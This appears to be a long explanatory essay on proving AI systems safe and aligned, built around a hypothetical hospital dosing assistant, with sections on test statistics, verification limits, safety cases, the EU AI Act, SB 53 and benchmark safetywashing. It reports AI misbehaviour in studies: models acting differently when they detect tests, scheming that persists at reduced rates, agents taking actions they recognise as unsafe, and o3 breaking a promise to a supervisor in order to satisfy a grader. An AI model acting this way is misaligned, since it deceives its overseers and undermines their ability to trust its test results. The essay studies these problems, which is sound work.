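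The formula also depends on two assumptions. One is that the tests are independent. If the company made its 30,000 prescriptions by changing the patients' names in 30 templates, it has run something closer to 30 tests, and the bound rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten.

Using tests to support a claim of safety also assumes that the tests resemble real use. In medical tests, for example, imaginary patients tend to have tidy records, while real ones have missing weights and two entries for the same drug. The assumption is weaker still if a model can recognise a test and behaves differently in one. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, such as meeting a warning or restriction in the middle of a long task. All six models did worse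 in the tests. This is less worrying than if they had done worse in real use, but a developer still can't predict the number of real failures by multiplying the test failure rate by the number of users. The gap was also larger for some models than for others, so the tests could rank two models in the wrong order.

A hospital can partly avoid the problem by running the assistant silently on real orders for two months, while doctors work as before, and comparing the results. That would give the hospital about 33,000 test cases from its own patients.

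### Which proofs are out of reach

A proof could cover every input, which no number of tests can do. Großmann collects results on two obstacles to finding such proofs, only one of which applies to the AI systems people use now.

The first obstacle is undecidability. A question is undecidable if no procedure answers it correctly in every case, however long it runs. Suppose a harmful action is added to the end of a computer program. The action happens only if the program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program. Henry Gordon Rice later extended this result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) therefore treats alignment as a property of what a program computes, and calls a procedure that would check it for any program a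 "universal alignment verifier".

These theorems are about idealised computers with unlimited memory. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, applies them to some theoretical versions of the transformer but acknowledges that they don't cover the language models in use, which read a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. Someone could in principle test every input to such a model, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of just ten tokens. A computer that checked a billion billion of them a second would need more than 10²⁴ years.

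The second obstacle, which does apply to these models, is the amount of computation required. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete. In the worst case, every known method for such problems takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this. Großmann cites a more recent result that the memory needed can also grow exponentially for one idealised type of transformer.

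Yao reaches a similar conclusion from logic, using a system that acts safely exactly when its input makes a formula with *m* yes-or-no variables true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations of values, and nobody knows a fast general way to check that.

Yao argues that this matters in practice because society will demand failure rates below one in a billion from powerful systems. But the proof applies only when the tolerated failure rate is below one in 2ᵐ. With 30 variables there are about 1.07 billion inputs, so a system that fails on only one of them meets the one-in-a-billion limit, and the proof doesn't show that this limit is hard to check. With 29 variables the proof applies, but an ordinary computer could try all 537 million inputs. Yao claims that the limit falls within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system, but that range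 shrinks as *m* grows, so the limit falls outside it for systems with 30 or more variables.

Yao has a better argument for caring about the worst case. A failure rate is an average over inputs, so a low rate gives little assurance if an attacker, or the system itself, is searching for an input that causes a failure. This is persuasive for an agent that might work against its overseers, but less so for the dosing assistant, whose inputs mostly depend on who is ill.

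Agarwal combines the limits of computation and of testing into a trilemma. An ideal checking procedure would never pass a misaligned system, never reject an aligned one, and finish in a reasonable time. Agarwal argues that a procedure can meet any two of these requirements but not all three.

The part about testing uses a toy system with one setting, θ, between 0 and 1. The system answers "yes" to every number above θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give different answers only on numbers between those two, so a tester who tries none of those numbers can't tell the aligned system from the misaligned one. But a tester who knew the limit was 0.05 would try that number first, which would settle nearly every case. Agarwal's figure for how much testers must miss assumes that the limit lies in the middle of the widest gap between the numbers they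 tried.

The argument also assumes that testers see only the system's answers, because anyone who could open the system could read θ directly. This half of the trilemma therefore fits the hospital, which can only send questions to the language model, better than it fits the developer, which has the weights. The developer can read its billions of weights but has no practical way to work out what they do together.

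### What people can still prove

All these results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that works quickly for every system, but many particular systems are easy to check, just as it is easy to see that a program containing only the line "print hello" will finish.

One fast method, interval bound propagation, takes a range of inputs to a network and computes lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0.5 and 1, one unit computes 2x, another computes x, and the output is the first minus the second. The first unit lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0.5 and 1, so the output is at least 1 − 1 = 0. This bound holds for every input in the range, but it is loose because the method treats the units as if they could vary independently. The output is actually 2x − x = x, which never falls below 0.5. Splitting the range into ten pieces and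 bounding each one separately raises the bound to 0.45. Splitting each input's range into ten takes 100 pieces for two inputs and 10²⁰ for 20 inputs.

Agarwal used this method on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to try to prove that the output stayed at or above 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. The method succeeded for regions covering up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as an example of the trilemma, but the network was only 95% accurate, so the property may have been false in part of the square. If so, an inconclusive result was correct there. Slower methods can also give exact answers for a network this small. Proofs of certified robustness for image classifiers show that larger networks can have guarantees too, if the guarantee is narrow enough.

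The dosing assistant's cap is easier to prove things about than its language model, because the cap is a few lines of ordinary code that compare a dose with the maximum in a table and blank the screen if the dose is too high. An engineer could prove that the screen never displays a dose above that maximum, whatever the language model does. The proof wouldn't show that the table is right, or that the maximum is low enough for a frail patient.

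David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious version of this idea in 2024 under the name Guaranteed Safe AI. Their approach needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Großmann objects that the guarantee is only as good as the world model, and that an accurate one is hard to build for an open environment. For the hospital, the model would have to include how attentive a pharmacist is at the end of a night shift.

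### A safety case for the assistant

In practice, people have to combine test results, proofs and records of use, because each covers only part of the question. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

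A safety case starts with a claim, which an argument breaks down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a coding agent and also records "defeaters", or things that could undo a claim.

For the hospital, the main claim might be that the assistant causes no more than two serious injuries a year among adult patients. Three smaller claims support it.

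| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| At most one suggestion in 1,000 is dangerously wrong | Pharmacists checked 30,000 suggestions on real orders and found 20 dangerous errors | The developer updates the language model |
| Staff catch at least 90% of dangerous errors | Staff caught 97 of 100 errors that the hospital planted last month | Real errors are harder to spot than planted ones |
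| At most one missed error in ten causes a serious injury | The hospital's records of past dosing errors | The hospital begins to treat frailer patients |

The argument that connects them is the familiar multiplication:

200,000 × 0.001 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 2 serious injuries a year

The test results have to be better than the claims require, to allow for chance. Twenty errors in 30,000 is a rate of one in 1,500, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is just under one in 1,000. If staff had caught 94 of the planted errors instead of 97, the true share they miss could plausibly be 11%, and the results would not support the second claim.

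The multiplication assumes that staff catch the worst errors as reliably as the mild ones, which may be wrong. If the argument is written down, a reviewer can question that assumption, and the hospital can see what to keep checking, such as the share of errors that staff catch.

A safety case can be useful before a system is ready. The claim in the coding agent's safety case is only that someone could argue the agent is safe to deploy once certain controls were working. This helps the company decide whether to pay for those controls.

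### The dispute over developers' safety cases

AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute have taken up safety cases since 2024, often citing their use in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, argue that the developers use the name but leave out much of the method. If so, the record of safety cases in those industries gives little reason to expect the developers' version to work for AI.

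They mainly complain that AI safety cases start too late. Engineers in those industries begin a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they scrap the system. The AI versions mostly come after a model exists and rely on testers not having found it doing anything terrible. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

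They find gaps in the arguments too. One published example puts evidence directly under the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two. The hospital would make the same mistake if it wrote "the assistant is safe" above a list of test scores without explaining why the test patients resembled its own.

They also question limiting the analysis to catastrophes, which some authors define as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic, for example, limited its February 2026 risk report to a small number of "particularly salient catastrophic risks". A model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard before anyone knows whether it will harm ten people or 10,000, so an analysis that starts from the size of the disaster may miss it.

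OpenAI has addressed some of this, at least in writing. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for research and internal use as well as for public release.

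OpenAI's excuse is fair, because a new model may have abilities that nobody planned, whereas aircraft engineers know what a wing is for. Feakins and colleagues accept that many older quantitative methods will work poorly for AI, and their own example shows why. They cite a finding by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, that a training method cut a model's rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and they suggest that the developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But that rate was measured in tests and might not hold in real use. Even if it did, a million opportunities to scheme could produce up to 10,000 attempts. Starting the safety case earlier would not make the measured rate more reliable, though it might lead a developer to choose a design that schemes less.

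Another criticism is that safety cases encourage wishful thinking. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and would prefer that developers focus on gathering evidence. People who have to argue for a conclusion tend to notice whatever supports it. Assurance specialists call this problem "paper safety", and listing defeaters helps only if someone looks for them.

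METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports suggest that outsiders are more likely to look for problems, but outside checks seem to be rare in research. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. The sample is small, and Navaie calculates that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations.

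### Evidence for "safe", "aligned" and "meets the standard"

The hospital could count injuries to support the claim that the assistant is safe, but this would take a long time. By the 3/n rule, a year without a serious injury is compatible with a true average of up to three a year. The board's limit is two, so the hospital would need 18 months without one. Even if the true average were one a year, half the limit, the chance of going 18 months without one would be only 22%. Errors that staff catch are much more common than injuries, so the hospital can learn faster from those if it also has good evidence for the other steps in its safety case. It would have to start collecting data again whenever the software, the staff or the patients changed much.

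Whether a test is good evidence of alignment depends on what "aligned" means. If it means only that the assistant displays the dose in the guidelines, the pharmacists' check of 30,000 suggestions is good evidence. If it means that the assistant is *trying* to do what the hospital wants, correct doses are weak evidence, because a system whose only goal was approval would usually display them too.

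Researchers have to make such motives conflict to tell them apart. *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”*, an article in the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 (2026), describes an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI that did this. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file and then could finish its task only by editing it. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training followed the grader rather than the leaders, breaking the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

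That is strong evidence against alignment with the company's intentions. A model that kept its promise in both cases would have provided much weaker evidence of alignment, because it might still fail in some other conflict. If misalignment is a hidden property of a model's computations, as Anthropic defines it, even a long series of such tests would provide only indirect evidence.

"Meets the standard" is usually the easiest of the three claims to show, because the requirements are written down. If a standard requires every screen to display doses in milligrams and the assistant has 40 screens, an examiner can look at all 40. Because someone will have to check each requirement, the people who draft standards have a reason to prefer ones that are easy to check. This makes certification affordable, but it also tempts them to leave out things that are harder to check, such as whether pharmacists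 stay alert.

For some standards, showing that a system complies is as hard as showing that it is safe. The strictest level for railway electronics allows less than one hazardous failure per 100 million hours. Showing this by testing a single device would take 300 million hours without a hazardous failure, or about 34,000 years. Engineers instead measure how often the individual components fail and calculate the rate for the whole device from its design. Nobody knows how to do this for a language model, because its weights don't have failure rates of their own. If a standard for dosing assistants set such a limit for the language model, showing that the model met it would be as hard as showing that the model was safe.

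## How laws and company policies use the four terms

Lawmakers require companies to assess and reduce the risks of AI, and for some products they also require an outside check. Engineers set a maximum failure rate for railway electronics, but lawmakers have mostly not tried to set one for AI.

The broadest law is the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It has one set of rules for high-risk systems, such as medical products, and another for general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the dosing assistant. California has SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, and SB 813, a voluntary scheme for outside checks. NIST, the American standards agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary guidance. The leading developers also have their own safety frameworks. The table describes these laws and policies as of December 2026.

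| Instrument | Who has the duties | Safety | Risk assessment | Outside check | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Mainly the maker, some for the user | Remaining risk must be acceptable | Compulsory | Compulsory for some products | No duty |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models (in force) | The developer | Developer must reduce systemic risks | Compulsory | No certificate | Developer describes its work on it |
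| SB 53 (in force) | Developers of the largest models | No limit | Compulsory for the largest companies | None | Developer reports some signs of misalignment |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Nobody | One of seven traits | Recommended | No certificate | Not one of the traits |
| SB 813 (from January 2027, voluntary) | Verifiers that take part | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard | Its purpose | No duty |
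| Company frameworks (in use) | The company itself | Company sets the limit | Yes | Sometimes | Evidence about risk |

### The hospital assistant under the EU AI Act

If the hospital is in the EU, the assistant counts as high-risk by what the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) calls the "product safety route". This is because the assistant is a medical device, and the EU's medical-device law requires an outside check of software that informs treatment decisions. A program that only booked the hospital's appointments would not be high-risk by this route.

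Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is how the hospital's team calculated it. The company has to consider harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. For example, withholding doses more often from patients with foreign names could be discrimination by the assistant even if every patient recovered.

The main duty is in Article 9. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the company to run a risk management system for as long as the product exists. The company must identify known and foreseeable risks, estimate them for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and update this work as data from real use come in. It must also consider whether the product is likely to harm people under 18.

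The risk that remains after these measures must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't set a numerical limit or specify who decides, so the company makes the first judgment. A company might accept an average of three serious injuries a year at each hospital that uses its product, while this hospital's board accepts only two. The product could then comply with the Act and still be unsafe by the hospital's standard.

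Testing has a similar gap. The company must test the assistant against thresholds it has set in advance, but Article 9 doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Suppose the threshold is one dangerous error in 1,000 suggestions, and the company sees one error in 1,000 tests. It could report that the assistant met the threshold. But if the true rate were one in 500, twice the limit, the company would have about a 41% chance of seeing no more than one error.

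The Act might have prevented the hospital's injuries. The staff's growing inattention is a foreseeable risk, and the Act elsewhere requires makers to design for people's tendency to rely too much on a machine. The hospital would also have duties, such as assigning oversight to trained staff and monitoring how the assistant performs. If it had measured and reported the falling catch rate, the company would have had to consider that. But if it had watched only for software faults, it would have had nothing to report until patients were hurt.

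A company can show that it complies by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU lists in its Official Journal. A product that conforms to one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and according to the European Parliament, the first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. The rest are still in development. A quality management standard can support a presumption about the company's procedures but not about its doses.

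The next step is the conformity assessment, and the product determines who carries it out. The assistant goes to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to examine such products. That body will check it against both the medical-device law and the AI Act. For most of the other high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as software that ranks job applicants, the maker assesses its own product, which in certification terms is only a declaration. Makers of some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits can also assess their own products, but only if they follow harmonised standards.

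The company then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and adds the CE mark. In the original text of the Act, which the legal database AGORA reproduces, the mark can be digital, and if a notified body was involved, its number follows the mark. A buyer therefore can't tell from the letters "CE" alone whether any outsider has examined the product. The assistant already has a CE mark because it is a medical device, but in December 2026 that mark covers only the medical-device law. From August 2028, an identical mark on a new product will also cover the AI Act.

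### What the digital omnibus changed

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses that the Act lists, and from August 2027 to products such as the assistant. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. It cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

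Products already on the market have longer to comply. If the company sells even one copy of the assistant before August 2028, it can keep selling that version without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. This exemption is more useful for a machine that stays the same for ten years than for software that changes every month, although a company might delay improving the assistant to avoid a new assessment. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

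The omnibus is also meant to avoid duplicate work. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and makers can then skip the matching parts of the AI Act. Notified bodies for medical devices and other products can check the AI requirements before they have a separate designation under the Act, but they must apply for one by 28 January 2028. Machinery has moved to a list of products to which most of the Act doesn't apply directly, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law. The same could happen to the hospital's assistant. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission suggested revising the list for medical devices, but the omnibus did not move them.

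The omnibus also narrows the definition of a "safety component", so that AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient doesn't become high-risk unless its failure would endanger people. It adds a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers both makers who intend their systems to produce this material and those who fail to take reasonable precautions against it.

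The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly gave Brussels more time. This is largely true for the assistant, because the company's duties under Article 9 haven't changed. But a year's delay matters to patients. If the Act would have prevented one serious injury a year at each of 1,000 hospitals, the delay would lead to 1,000 more injuries.

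### General-purpose models

Since August 2025, the developer of the language model inside the assistant has had to document the model and give companies that build on it the information they need. If the model was already on sale then, the developer has until August 2027 to comply.

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter (a number the model learns) and each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trained on 20 trillion tokens would have needed about

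6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

which is just over the line. Its developer must evaluate the model, try to provoke failures, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These developers don't need a notified body, a certificate or a CE mark for the model. Most leading developers have signed a Code of Practice that experts drew up for the Commission in 2025, although Meta refused. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, tests the model, compares the results with that level and sends a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation;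 and loss of control.

The European Parliament notes that the Commission presents the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but only a standard creates a presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. This may be wise, because a standard needs a passing threshold, and nobody knows what test result would show that a model won't escape its developer's control. The drawback is that each developer proposes its own limit, and the AI Office has to decide case by case whether that limit is good enough.

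### SB 53 and the NIST framework

SB 53 took effect in California on 1 January 2026. It requires large AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). Tech Policy Press describes it as a more limited version of a bill that the governor vetoed a year before signing this one.

California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Under the law, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more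 than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, so the hospital's six injuries a year would not count, however many years they continued.

The law lets a company decide how much risk to accept but requires it to make that limit public. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the framework. The company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore hold a company to its published standard, but a company that wants to take more risk can lower that standard before it acts.

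NIST's 2023 framework has no penalties. It recommends that organisations assign responsibility for AI risk, work out the context in which they will use a system, measure its risks and deal with them. "Safe" is one of its seven traits of trustworthy AI. The others are valid and reliable, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair.

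NIST defines a safe system as one that doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. This is close to the engineers' meaning, and NIST treats reliability as a separate trait, as Leveson does. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate and how to trade one trait against another. For example, a dosing assistant that read more of each patient's record might make fewer errors but protect privacy less. An organisation can say it follows NIST's framework, but NIST doesn't certify this.

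### Legal protection for models that pass a check

Some American lawmakers want companies to volunteer for outside checks. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a system in which a company would ask an independent verification organisation to certify that it meets a heightened standard of care, for example on children's safety. In return, the company would get some protection from lawsuits.

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless they had caused the harm by intentional misconduct, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The governor signed a later version on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January. In a press release, the California State Senate describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework" for independent assessments and the first of its kind in the country. A companion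 law creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

The findings of such a check would depend on its criteria. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft described two kinds of audit. One checks whether a model complies with state law, and the other compares it with an "advanced safety standard". For an advanced model, the first kind of audit could show that the developer had published and followed its framework, as SB 53 requires, without showing whether the framework was good.

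Under Ohio's House Bill 628, the state's attorney general would license the verifiers of AI models and could revoke their licences. If a verified model injured someone, courts would presume that the company was not liable unless the injured person rebutted that presumption, according to an official analysis for the Ohio General Assembly. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of the idea.

Suppose a redesign of the dosing assistant would cost the software company $1.5 million a year and prevent three serious injuries. Every injured patient sues, 60% of them win, and each win costs the company $1 million. The redesign then saves

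3 × 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $1,800,000

a year in damages, so it pays for itself. If the presumption cuts the patients' success rate to 20%, the saving falls to $600,000 and the company has no financial reason to go ahead. The patients are worse off unless the verifier insists on the redesign.

Supporters could reply that a verifier can demand a change before an injury, while lawsuits come after it. That argument is good if verifiers are strict, but companies can choose a lenient one, as they can with certifiers, and the legal protection gives them more reason to do so.

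Congress has also considered national rules. A June 2026 draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with greater duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill is much closer to SB 53 than to Ohio's exchange of certificates for protection.

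### Companies' own rules

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, commits the company to publishing regular risk reports. These include the reports that rated its misalignment risk first "very low" and then "low". In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In Version 3, it no longer promises to do so regardless of what competitors do, and it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it, but every competitor could give the same reason for not pausing.

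The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When a model reaches a "High" threshold, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. At a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework works in much the same way.

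Under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, the company judges itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to take over part of that role. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses five of them: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block training that it considered too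 risky.

The embedded evaluators could matter most for the quality of evidence. An evaluator working inside Anthropic might have noticed the eleven-month lapse in its biological-weapons filters. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their outlook.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz is frustrated that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Anthropic would also have to obey these rules, and it could afford to comply more easily than a small competitor. That is a reason to look closely at the details, but a rule that benefits the company that proposed it can still be a good one.

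### Where alignment comes in

Neither the EU nor California requires a model to be aligned. The preamble of the AI Act mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a possible source of systemic risk. Under an annex to the Act, developers of the most capable models must describe their alignment work in the technical documents, along with their testing. The Code of Practice lists misalignment with human intent or values among the tendencies developers should consider when looking for risks.

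SB 53 instead addresses misalignment through incident reporting. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that lied to its developer about a trivial task would not meet that description, though it might be just as misaligned.

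Company frameworks mostly treat alignment as evidence too. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the safeguards that could reduce the risk from a misaligned model include value alignment, reliable obedience to instructions, outside monitoring, and a lack of the abilities needed to act alone. A developer could therefore release a model whose alignment it doubted if the other safeguards were strong enough. Amodei likewise writes in his November essay that the danger of losing control depends on how carefully a developer trains a model, how well people can look inside it, and whether the developer holds it back "when something looks wrong". The documents that set alignment targets, such as Anthropic's constitution, are separate from these frameworks.

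Some governments require AI to fit particular values without calling this alignment. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under technical guidance from 2024, the provider tests this by sampling at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. This amounts to a test of value alignment, but it covers only what the model writes.

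## Separate questions or one governance problem

When lawmakers and AI companies deal with alignment, risk and outside checks at all, they mostly treat them as separate duties. Scholars disagree about whether these are several problems or one. Some want to distinguish them more sharply, because people easily mistake a good answer to one question for an answer to another. Others think the question that matters is who controls AI systems and for whose benefit, and that the separate terms distract from it.

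### The case for separation

The hospital's dosing assistant posed four problems, and each needed someone different to fix it. Only the language model's developer could have corrected the alignment problem, which was the assistant's tendency to please doctors. The hospital's managers could have made the assistant safer by keeping staff alert. Anyone willing to plant false suggestions could have replaced the guess in the risk assessment with a measurement. Only a standards committee could have extended the certificate to cover staff attention.

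A board that asked only whether the assistant was "trustworthy" might have heard yes from the certifier and stopped there. Since an aligned system can be unsafe and a misaligned one safe, passing one kind of check is weak evidence about the others. (This doesn't conflict with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety as a research field, because one field can ask many questions.)

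Merging the terms can also hide what alignment requires beyond avoiding harm. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that most alignment research aims to prevent harm, and that a system can become safer without getting better at helping people live well. If the assistant left the screen blank for every patient with weak kidneys, it would never suggest a wrong dose for them, but it wouldn't help them either.

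### Safetywashing

The best evidence for treating these as separate questions comes from research on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions used to compare models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting general gains in ability as progress on safety.

This could easily mislead the hospital. Suppose again that a more capable model cut the assistant's dangerous errors from 200 a year to 29, but the 10 caused by the assistant's tendency to please doctors remained. The company could advertise the drop of more than 85% as a major success in alignment.

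To see how often benchmarks allow this, Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and calculated the weighted total that best separated the models. This total captured about 71% of the variation in the scores, so they used it as a measure of general ability. They then compared the models' ranking on this measure with their ranking on various safety benchmarks. In the table, 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, 0% that they were unrelated, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other.

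| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It avoids stereotypes common in the US | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids ruthless behaviour in text games | −50% |
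| Sycophancy | It doesn't echo the user's opinion | −67% |

The first three mostly measure how capable a model is, so a developer could raise its scores just by training a bigger model. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with one another. More capable models did worse on the last two. ETHICS tests what a model knows about morality, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test look at what it tends to do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of tests for AI agents, describes a similar gap, in which agents recognise that an action is unsafe and take it anyway.

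Even the choice of formula can turn a safety measure into a measure of ability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and always says it is 60% sure, while another answers 90% correctly and always says 80%. Their scores are

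0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.10

The second model has the better score even though only the first model's confidence matches its accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, whereas a measure of calibration error alone had a 20% correlation.

Later work has found the same problem in newer models, and has also found that benchmarks with the same label often disagree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models, about half of them from after October 2024, on 56 benchmarks. Reasoning benchmarks ranked the models in similar orders, but benchmarks that claimed to measure bias often disagreed with one another, as did those that claimed to measure refusal of harmful requests. Scoring method was about twice as strong a predictor of agreement between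 benchmarks as the concept they were supposed to measure.

One of their examples is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. The models' accuracy on BBQ followed their scores on reasoning tests more closely than their scores on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model.

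For agents, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether a developer could use one safety score in place of another. One benchmark, R-Judge, shows a model records of what agents did and asks whether each is unsafe. Its main score combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which earns it

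2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

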